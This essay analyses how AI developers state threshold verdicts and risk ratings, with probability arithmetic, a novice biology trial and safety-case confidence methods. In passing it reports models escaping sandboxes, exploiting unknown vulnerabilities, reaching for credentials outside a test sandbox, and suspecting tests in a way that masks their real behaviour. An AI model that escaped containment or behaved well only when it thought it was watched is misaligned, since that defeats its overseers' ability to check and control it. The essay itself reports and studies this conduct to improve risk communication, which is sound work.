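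Mowshowitz rejects the verdict on automated research. Days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. An estimate of 1.9 that might be as high as 3 is hard to distinguish from "twice as fast", so a verdict this close to a round number should include a range.

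In the September card, Anthropic had given two other reasons for rating this risk as low: the model "remains well below" the company's human researchers and engineers, and the model's contribution to the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The first reason is reassuring if the evidence supports it. The second is weaker, because a model can cross a threshold while staying on trend.

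### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On September 1, OpenAI announced that the model had crossed the threshold.

In that announcement, OpenAI gave two ways a model could reach Critical. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it could devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

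Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the evidence. OpenAI worried that models might have seen public tests in training, so it built a new test from serious vulnerabilities that had only recently become public. Astra went beyond the task and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In separate expert-led tests, it found new flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox (the barrier meant to contain hostile code) and ran commands on the host computer. It also broke into a hardened operating system and turned an ordinary account into one with full control.

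These results are alarming, and OpenAI had good reason to act on them, but deciding that they met the definition still took judgment. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and outsiders may wonder how much the experts did in tests that experts led. OpenAI may answer that the results were strong enough to settle both points. In the launch card, OpenAI (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level" and did not state its confidence alongside that claim.

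A flat "yes" needs less hedging than a flat "no". Breaking into a hardened browser once shows that a model can do it, even if its other attempts failed, whereas a hundred failures don't prove that it can't, because better tools or a more patient attacker might succeed. The developer also has less reason to reach a "yes" carelessly, because much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer itself.

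Confidence can still matter after a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, as the November verdict on GPT-6.2 shows. OpenAI determined in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that both new models were Critical in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives some of the figures behind this verdict. On vulnerabilities in Chrome and its V8 engine disclosed between June and August, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 50.5 percent for the lighter model, Sol, and 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

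OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, so the 15 failures count against the verdict, unlike the rest of the evidence. They probably don't overturn it, because "fully protected" may be a stricter standard than "hardened" and the new model did much better than a predecessor that had already qualified. Still, "Critical, although neither model defeated a fully protected target" would inform a reader better than "Critical" alone. Because of the verdict, OpenAI tightened its default restrictions, and it accepts that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. People affected by this have an interest in knowing how firm the verdict is.

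OpenAI also determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement and that Sol had not. Before expanding Astra's use inside the company, it tested the model's behavior, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that can monitor and stop the models' tasks. In biology, OpenAI determined that the models were High. This implies that they aren't Critical, but OpenAI doesn't say so in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He doubts that they are Critical, though he is "not so confident that they don't" deserve the label. Critical was the threshold still in doubt, and OpenAI had tested for it, so a separate sentence giving the result and the likelihood that the models had reached it would have been more informative.

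### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that trigger before a model reaches the critical level. In a close case, it can also report that a model has reached the alert threshold without claiming that the model has the dangerous capability.

Suppose evaluators believe that a score of 80 on some test indicates the critical level, and they set the alert at 60. A model that scores 65 sets off the alert. The evaluators can state this as a fact, because it depends on the score and not on anyone's opinion about the critical level. Because they committed to the alert in advance, they also can't decide after seeing the 65 that it isn't worth worrying about.

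How much an alert means depends on the gap. If each new model gains about 8 points, a gap of 20 points lasts for two or three releases, and a gap of 5 might not last for one. If a developer announces an alert without describing the gap, readers can't tell whether the warning is early or late. The alert is also informative only once, because the next models, at 72 and 79, will set it off too, even though the danger has grown each time. After that, the developer needs to give a likelihood or add further alerts to show the difference.

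OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Anthropic's old "sufficiently far" rule are similar buffers. Anthropic's rule was the most demanding because it put the burden of proof on the claim of safety, but it was also the vaguest because Anthropic had to judge what counted as far enough.

### "Low" and "very low"

A threshold verdict is about what a model can do. The risk ratings in Anthropic's risk reports also account for how likely someone is to misuse the model, how well the safeguards work and how bad the result would be, so a very capable model behind good filters can be a low risk.

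The February report contained four ratings:

| Type of risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

Only the rating for novel weapons gives a level of risk and then comments on the state of knowledge, much as climate scientists and intelligence analysts do. The first and third ratings use "not negligible" to set a rough lower bound. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already used similar wording in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating for automated research had no such qualifier, so Anthropic presumably considered that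 risk the smallest of the four.

Just below the table, Anthropic summarized that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". A director who read only that sentence would have missed the differences between the ratings and the substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. Anthropic then used the low ratings to argue that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society.

Anthropic gave no number for any of the four ratings, though it used numbers elsewhere in the report. It said it was concerned with sabotage that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of other catastrophes, and in a footnote it gave an increase of 50 percent or more as an example. With a similar footnote for "very low", readers would have known whether Anthropic meant one chance in fifty or one in a million.

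In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". (Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.) Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the assessment came alongside news of Model 2, an unreleased model apparently stronger than Anthropic's best public one. In the September card Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after it had disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

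In the IPCC's terms, greater uncertainty should lower the confidence level and leave the likelihood unchanged. But Anthropic's reasoning that greater uncertainty raises the risk estimate can be sound. Suppose assessors are nearly sure that a risk is 0.1 percent, then learn something that makes them think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. Their overall estimate rises to about 0.6 percent, even though they still think 0.1 percent is the most likely figure. The developer should then report both the higher estimate and the lower confidence. Reporting only "low" would suggest that the developer had found the models to be riskier, when new tests could bring the estimate back down.

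The rating for known weapons changed for a different reason. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons should have been running from May 2025, but they were off for conversations with its contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the August report. The February rating had relied partly on those filters, and a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic retroactively made that rating less favorable, though no worse than "low". The error was in an assumption about the safeguards, not in the assessment of what the models could do, so a confidence level based only on capability tests would have missed it.

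The same commentary reports that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction because the best tests had saturated. Anthropic likewise wrote in September that it would "continue" to rate this risk as low. But the February rating was "very low", so the rating had risen between the two reports, and a reader who saw only the word "continue" would not know that.

### Corrections

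Developers rate risk with so few words that a one-word error can change the whole message. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 whose summary rated the misalignment risk as "low", then corrected the rating to "very low". Two months later it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Someone who read the uncorrected summary in June and the next card in September would have seen "low" both times and concluded that nothing had changed, although Anthropic had become more worried in between.

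| Date | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | Low in the card's summary, corrected to very low |
| August 2026 | Low |
| September 2026 | Low rather than very low |
| November 2026 | Low |

A reader could not have spotted the slip from the word "low" alone. If the summary had given a range, a reader might have noticed that it didn't match the rest of the document. Printing the previous rating beside the new one also helps, as Anthropic did in September when it wrote "low rather than very low".

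Some corrections change the evidence but not the verdict. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and clarified several passages three days later. One clarification was that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the change on the first pages, and OpenAI keeps a similar log for its cards. But a board that received the original PDF would still need someone to tell it that the evidence was narrower than it had appeared.

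The rating can also stay the same while the evidence changes considerably. In November Anthropic again called the risk low for Mythos 5.2. It had run more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, down from 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would produce the same figures. So the likelihood of bad behavior may have fallen while confidence in the estimate fell too, and a rating of "low" doesn't show either change.

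### The graded claims of August 2026

The August report has the most elaborate wording of any of these documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month built the assessment of misalignment from eight numbered claims, several of them with a grade of likelihood. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". "Pervasive" means that a model would misbehave across a wide range of situations, as opposed to a few specific ones. Anthropic supported the claim with four others:

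- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce bad behavior suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the specific training of these models produced it.
- Given Anthropic's tests of the models' alignment, it is "unlikely".

This improves on a single word in a summary table because an outside expert can see which argument Anthropic considers weak and challenge it. The IPCC's traceable accounts serve the same purpose. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

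None of the four supporting claims is as strong as the conclusion. That can be legitimate, because separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds. Let each "unlikely" argument, taken alone, bring the probability down to 25 percent, and each "somewhat unlikely" argument bring it down to 40 percent. In odds, the first kind multiplies by 1/3 and the second by 2/3. If all four arguments are independent, the combined odds are

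1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/81,

or a probability of about 5 percent, which most people would call very unlikely. If the arguments all depend on the same assumption, they count as little more than one, and the probability stays near 25 percent. The jump from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" therefore rests on independence. Undetected test awareness could undermine both the experience with earlier models and the tests of the current ones, so the four arguments probably overlap to some extent.

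It is unclear whether Anthropic meant the grades to stand for particular probability ranges. It put a section of definitions before the claims but gave no percentages in the claims themselves. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that rewrites the argument as a formula, lists the levels of the terms only in words, such as "very low" and "somewhat low", and notes that one term has no stated level.

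Borrowing another organization's scale doesn't solve the problem. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent to an American intelligence analyst and 0 to 10 percent to an IPCC author, and "somewhat unlikely" isn't on either scale or the British one. The numbers chosen greatly affect the result because the formula multiplies its terms. Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have this kind of misalignment. If that means 60 percent, the safeguards fail 40 percent of the time. On the American scale, the two claims together then give a probability of 2 to 8 percent, before multiplying by the term for which the LessWrong post found no level. If "very unlikely" means one in a thousand, they give 0.04 percent. Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was low is much easier to accept with the smaller figure.

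Anthropic gave one grade in relative terms, calling catastrophic harm from outside use of its models "unlikely compared with internal usage". Something can be unlikely compared with a probable event and still be fairly probable, so this grade depends on the one for internal usage, which has no number either.

Anthropic also published Claude's review of the assessment. A model may well spot gaps in an argument, but its approval of a report on whether models like it can be trusted shouldn't raise anyone's confidence much.

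### Which phrases have a published meaning?

Developers have mostly defined thresholds such as "Critical", but not the phrases they use to express how sure they are, such as "cannot rule out" or "some uncertainty".

| Phrase | Used for | Published meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet determined" | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 safeguards | Partly: Anthropic's policy stated the consequence, but not how likely a crossing was |
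| No "definitive evidence", precautionary approach | GPT-5, High in biology | Partly: OpenAI defines High, but not "definitive" |
| "Treating" as High | GPT-5.6 models, biology and cybersecurity | Partly: OpenAI defines High and its safeguards, but the phrase gives no likelihood |
| "Conservatively" treated as CB-1 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Partly: Anthropic defines CB-1, but not "conservatively" |
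| "Cannot rule out" | GPT-6 Astra in August, Critical in cybersecurity | Partly: OpenAI defines Critical, but the phrase gives no likelihood |
| "Determined" to meet a threshold | GPT-6.2 models, Critical in cybersecurity | Yes for the threshold; no confidence stated |
| Has CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes for the thresholds; no for "some uncertainty" |
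| Alert threshold reached | Google DeepMind's models | Yes: an early trigger below the critical level, though its value depends on the gap |
| "Very low", "low" | Anthropic's risk ratings | No range given with the ratings |
| "Very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" | Claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | No percentages in the claims |

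## What does "cannot rule out" tell a decision maker?

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a crossing, as OpenAI did for Astra in August 2026, it means that its evidence did not meet a standard of proof, and it is not giving a probability. If a developer rules out a crossing only when it puts the likelihood below 5 percent, "cannot rule out" covers everything from 5 to 100 percent.

A reader can narrow this range slightly, because a developer that was nearly certain would presumably write "crossed". If the developer writes "crossed" only when the probability is above 95 percent, "cannot rule out" means a probability of 5 to 95 percent. A board still can't tell whether the model is more likely than not to have crossed the threshold.

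The standard for ruling out a crossing also varies. One company might require a likelihood below 1 percent and another might accept 20 percent. If each had a model with a 10 percent likelihood of having crossed, the stricter company would write "cannot rule out" and the other would write "not crossed", so the stricter company's report would sound more worrying even though the likelihood is the same.

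A developer can truthfully say "cannot rule out" both when it lacks evidence and when its evidence is alarming. It may not have tested its model, or it may have watched novices succeed at most of its proxy tasks. An untested model needs tests, while the other probably needs safeguards at once.

### Choosing the default

"We have no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold" puts the burden of proof the other way. The model counts as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. With "cannot rule out", it counts as dangerous until someone shows that it is safe. If proof in either direction takes 95 percent certainty, the same estimates produce these statements:

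| Likelihood of a crossing | Safe until proven dangerous | Dangerous until proven safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | "No evidence that it has crossed" | "Not crossed" |
| 30% | "No evidence that it has crossed" | "Cannot rule out that it has crossed" |
| 70% | "No definitive evidence that it has crossed" | "Cannot rule out that it has crossed" |
| 98% | "Crossed" | "Crossed" |

Between 5 and 95 percent, a writer can choose the conclusion by choosing the default, without misstating a single result.

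The default also affects how much a developer gains from careful testing. If models count as safe until proven dangerous, a developer benefits from running a small trial, because it will rarely detect an effect. Starting from "cannot rule out" removes that benefit, because the model is treated as dangerous until proven safe and a small trial can't clear it. Since the developer decides how large the trial is, this is a good reason to prefer "cannot rule out" as the starting point.

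A developer can also use different defaults for different thresholds. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and treated Opus 5 as if it had. But it "determined" that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, although the model had scored above the level Anthropic considers notable on both automated CB-2 tests. Anthropic relied on signs that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, another of its models. In one experiment where each model had to plan a protein-design campaign on its own, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other.

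This evidence is relevant, but it comes from three runs, and it places Opus 5 below CB-2 only if Mythos 5 is also below CB-2. "Full confidence" would have been just as hard to reach for this threshold.

### The novice laboratory trial

The best public evidence on whether models help novices in a real laboratory can support either default. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

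Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks served as proxies for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

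Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

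Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up in handling liquids and a final exercise in measuring RNA, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. The result suggests that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent probability that they help at all. People with models also got further through almost every step of the work.

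Whether these results rule out "significant" help depends on what "significant" means. The published interval allows a rough calculation, assuming that the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. (On that assumption the probability of any benefit is 85 percent, close to the published figure.)

| If "significant help" means multiplying success by at least | Probability that the models did so | Verdict if ruling out requires less than 5% |
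|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 40% | Cannot rule out |
| 2 | about 13% | Cannot rule out |
| 3 | about 1% | Ruled out |

These probabilities apply only to mid-2025 models helping novices with harmless tasks, so they aren't the likelihood that any model has crossed a real threshold. But they show how much the verdict depends on a definition that the developer may never have written down. "Cannot rule out" describes both the 40 percent and the 13 percent, so a decision maker can't tell from the phrase alone which one applies.

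### Three summaries of one result

A company that wanted to reassure its board could write:

In a randomized trial of 153 novices, AI models gave no significant help with the laboratory work needed to make a virus. Of the novices with models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

The numbers are correct, but the word "significant" is misleading. Here, "not significant" means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance. Most readers will take "significant" to mean "large", which is its sense in Anthropic's threshold of whether a model can "significantly help" someone make a weapon. A trial that was likely to miss a doubling of the odds can't show that the help was small. Journalists use the same shorthand. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the models gave "no significant uplift", a few paragraphs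 after explaining that AI companies could no longer rule out helping novices develop biological weapons. Both statements are true, but a significance test starts by assuming there is no effect, whereas the companies assume a model could help until they have evidence that it can't.

A campaigner who wanted to alarm the same board could write:

> AI models from mid-2025 made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at the laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, and the true figure could be as high as 2.6. Today's models are more capable.

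This version omits the lower end of the interval, where models make people less likely to succeed. It also leaves out that the researchers devised the analysis after the fact, and that no more people finished the core tasks with models than without. Hong and colleagues directly estimated the effect on completing all three core tasks as 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A bolder campaigner might instead cube 1.4, because there are three tasks, and claim an effect of nearly 3.

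An accurate summary has to be longer:

In one trial, four of 77 novices with mid-2025 AI models completed three laboratory tasks that resemble the work of making a virus, compared with five of 76 without models. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all five of the trial's tasks suggests that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models therefore probably helped, but are unlikely to have multiplied the chance of success by much more than 2.6. The trial did not cover newer models, experienced users or dangerous pathogens, and the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory.

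With this version, a director can see that the trial is evidence against a very large effect and only weak evidence against a moderate one.

A board would also want to know whether the result still holds for the model it is about to release. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND studied the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and models from 2026 are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same trial might come out differently today.

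The participants may also have used the models poorly. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, points out in a post for METR (2026) that 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that uploading more images helped with cell culture, the only task where they could check.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. Before they saw the trial's results, their median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would succeed without models and 27 percent with them. They also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.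 Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered this estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change. Still, a small downward revision seems about right for a surprising but imprecise result.

### The case for the phrase

A developer that says "cannot rule out" can apply safeguards early without claiming something it doesn't know. This matters because proof is slow. According to METR, the trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during the weeks when participants were in the laboratory. Filters against dangerous requests also take months to build. A company that waited for a trial to show its model was dangerous would release the model, and perhaps several successors,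 before the filters were ready.

"Cannot rule out" also describes the evidence accurately. In a post explaining its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) writes of a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing those tests isn't enough for a strong argument that the risk is high, so reporting the threshold as either "crossed" or "not crossed" would overstate what Anthropic knows.

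Anthropic argues that the exact verdict matters less once the safeguards are running. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applied this argument by treating models that had crossed the threshold the same as models for which Anthropic hadn't ruled that out. The argument is correct for any decision that would be the same at every likelihood in the range, such as whether to switch on filters that are worthwhile at any likelihood above 1 percent.

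Other decisions depend on the likelihood. Safeguards reduce risk but don't make all models equally safe. If filters stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse, the remaining risk from a model with a 90 percent likelihood of having crossed the threshold is still 18 times the risk from one with a 5 percent likelihood. A board needs to know the likelihood when it decides how much to spend on better filters, which customers to exempt from them, or whether to let anyone download the model.

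In the safeguards report, Anthropic justifies avoiding numbers by arguing that nobody can quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons "in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". That is true, but a developer can also give a probability as a judgment, as long as it labels it as one. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave numbers for a much vaguer risk. Their first answers differed widely (the middle half ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent), and a board would learn something from that disagreement too.

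### When every model gets the same verdict

"Cannot rule out" is informative only if some models don't receive that verdict. Imagine 100 new models, of which 10 have crossed a capability threshold, and tests that never clear a model that has crossed. If the tests clear 60 of the 90 models that have not crossed, the developer writes "cannot rule out" about the other 40. Ten of those 40 have crossed, so a reader who sees the phrase should raise the likelihood that the model has crossed from 10 to 25 percent. If the tests clear only 9 models, the phrase applies to the other 91 and the likelihood rises only to 11 percent.

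Companies used to clear models of dangerous biology capabilities by showing that they did worse than experts on written tests. But METR notes that OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, already beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. When a company now says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous biology capability, the reason may be that the tests have become so easy that they can't clear any model.

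A developer can also carry a precautionary label over from one model to the next without re-examining the evidence. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 because it was more capable than earlier models, such as Sonnet 4.6, that Anthropic had already treated as CB-1 out of caution. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it involved no finding that any of these models had crossed the threshold. The label also doesn't show how much capability increased between models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 run under the same level of protection, but on a virology test where experts averaged 22 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 47 percent and Opus 5 scored 59 percent.

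Requiring "full confidence" makes the problem worse, because no realistic evidence would provide it. Under that standard, "cannot rule out" will be true of every capable model from now on.

Repeated caution also makes it harder to win political support for action. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now accepts that its uncertainty makes "a weak external case" for joint action. A government is unlikely to regulate an industry because one company couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, especially if the company says so every few months. Treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold protects the users of that company's models, but it does little to establish that the danger is real.

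### When no stronger safeguard is ready

At a lower threshold, the obvious response to "cannot rule out" is to switch on safeguards that already exist. At the highest thresholds, the necessary safeguards may not exist. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and says achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic adds that the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might be impossible for one company to implement without collective action.

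A developer in this position can halt development, accept the risk or change the rule. Anthropic changed its rule in February 2026, before it reached those levels. It now separates the safeguards it will adopt on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic deserves credit for explaining the problem openly, and it says it chose not to define the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet. But the episode shows that a strict burden of proof gives a company a strong incentive to rewrite the requirement when the required action is very costly and the evidence can't rule out the capability.

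A decision maker most needs to know the likelihood, and "cannot rule out" could mean 6 percent or 60 percent. For a board that would halt development only above 30 percent, as in the earlier examples, the first calls for more testing and the second for stopping. The board also needs to know whether it could reverse a mistake. In his post for METR, Righetti suggests that some extra risk may be tolerable for a few months between trials if the developer can tighten the safeguards later and misuse is unlikely. A developer can't tighten the safeguards on a model it has already published for anyone to download.

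Better evidence on the thresholds for novel weapons will be hard to get, because they concern teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than novices, and because success is harder to define when nobody has done the task before. Righetti argues that researchers should spend less time proving that current models are safe and more time working out how to tell when future models are dangerous. For a developer, that means deciding in advance which result would lead it to report that a threshold has been crossed.

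The novice trial provides a baseline for such a rule. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine a repeat in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, and their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A developer could commit to treating a gap that large as crossing its novice threshold. Nobody yet has a comparable baseline for the expert thresholds, where a "yes" might require a halt.

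## Can a stated level of confidence be quantified and checked?

A board that needs to know whether the likelihood of a crossing is 6 percent or 60 percent will ask the developer for a number. The developer can always give one, but deriving it from the evidence is harder, and showing later that it was accurate is harder still. Safety engineers in other industries have worked for years on deriving such numbers from evidence, and their methods apply fairly directly here because a "not crossed" verdict is a kind of safety argument.

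### Putting numbers on an argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies one of these methods to a safety case for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example is an "inability" argument, which holds that the model can't do serious harm even without safeguards.

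Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so this safety case relies partly on noticing new attacks quickly and switching the model off. The researchers examined one small piece of it, an invented claim that the developer could detect a novel type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That claim holds only if three others do:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
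- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of learning that its safety claim is false.

Each of these three steps has some evidence behind it and an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, for a total of six parts. For example, a successful drill of the emergency shutdown counts only if the drill resembles a real emergency. The seventh part is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

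Assessors give each part a probability and then combine the seven in one of two ways. They can multiply the probabilities. Or they can add up the doubts, where the doubt about a part is 100 percent minus its probability, and subtract the total from 100 percent. If every part has the same probability *p*, the results are

*p*⁷ and 1 − 7(1 − *p*).

To reach 95 percent confidence overall, Barrett and colleagues needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each of seven parts. Multiplying the seven confidence levels gives 0.993⁷, or 95.2 percent. Adding the seven doubts of 0.7 percent gives a total doubt of 4.9 percent, which leaves 95.1 percent. Overall confidence falls quickly when the parts are less certain.

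| Probability of each of the seven parts | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding up doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 21% | 0% |

Few people could honestly be 99.3 percent sure that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. A full safety case also has many more than seven parts. With 70 parts at 99.3 percent each, multiplying the confidence levels gives 61 percent overall, and subtracting the summed doubts from 100 percent gives 51 percent.

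The arithmetic also penalizes thoroughness. Each assumption that is at all doubtful lowers the total, so a team that lists ten assumptions looks less sure than one that makes the same ten but lists only five. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who describe the method, allow assessors to raise the total by hand to compensate, but the result then depends on the size of the adjustment. They advise using the totals mainly to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest part. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of such numbers and only one had a positive view.

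The exercise was still useful because it showed which parts of the argument were weakest. A director who sees that the shutdown claim has a probability of 80 percent knows to ask about that claim, even if the total means little.

### A number for the strength of the evidence

Barrett and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the degree of belief that a claim is true. That is closer to what earlier sections called likelihood, and it doesn't show how good the evidence is. Their method also compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence came in, which comes closer to showing that.

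Suppose two evaluators are both 95 percent sure that a model has not crossed a threshold. Before testing, one was 93 percent sure and the other was 50 percent sure, so the tests moved the first by 2 points and the second by 45. Both would publish the same figure, but the first verdict rests almost entirely on what the evaluator already believed. If that belief was based on the last model, which was weaker, the board should worry about relying on the verdict.

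A small shift in probability after testing is no cause for concern if the model is tiny and was never likely to be dangerous. But the developer of a frontier model should be able to show that its tests changed its estimate, and could do so by reporting the probability from before testing next to the final one.

### What independence does to the total

Multiplying is correct only if the parts are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. They probably aren't independent in the seven-day example. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and team might support monitoring, updating and shutdown. A company that neglects one may well neglect all three.

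When an argument needs every part to hold, and the parts share causes of failure, they tend to fail together. The argument is then more likely to hold than multiplying the parts' probabilities suggests. For example, an argument with seven parts, each 90 percent likely to hold, has a 48 percent chance of holding if the parts are independent. That chance could be as high as 90 percent if the parts always fail together, or as low as 30 percent if no two ever do.

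Adding up doubts gives the lowest of these figures. This method doesn't require the doubts to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however they are related. A cautious board can therefore treat the result as a minimum, as long as it trusts the estimates for the parts.

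When several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, as with Anthropic's graded claims of August 2026, shared causes have the opposite effect and make the evidence weaker than it looks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose handling such links with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Users can update the network when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues argue that many companies' cyber thresholds rely only on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and have little connection to real-world evidence. They illustrate the Bayesian approach with AI-assisted phishing.

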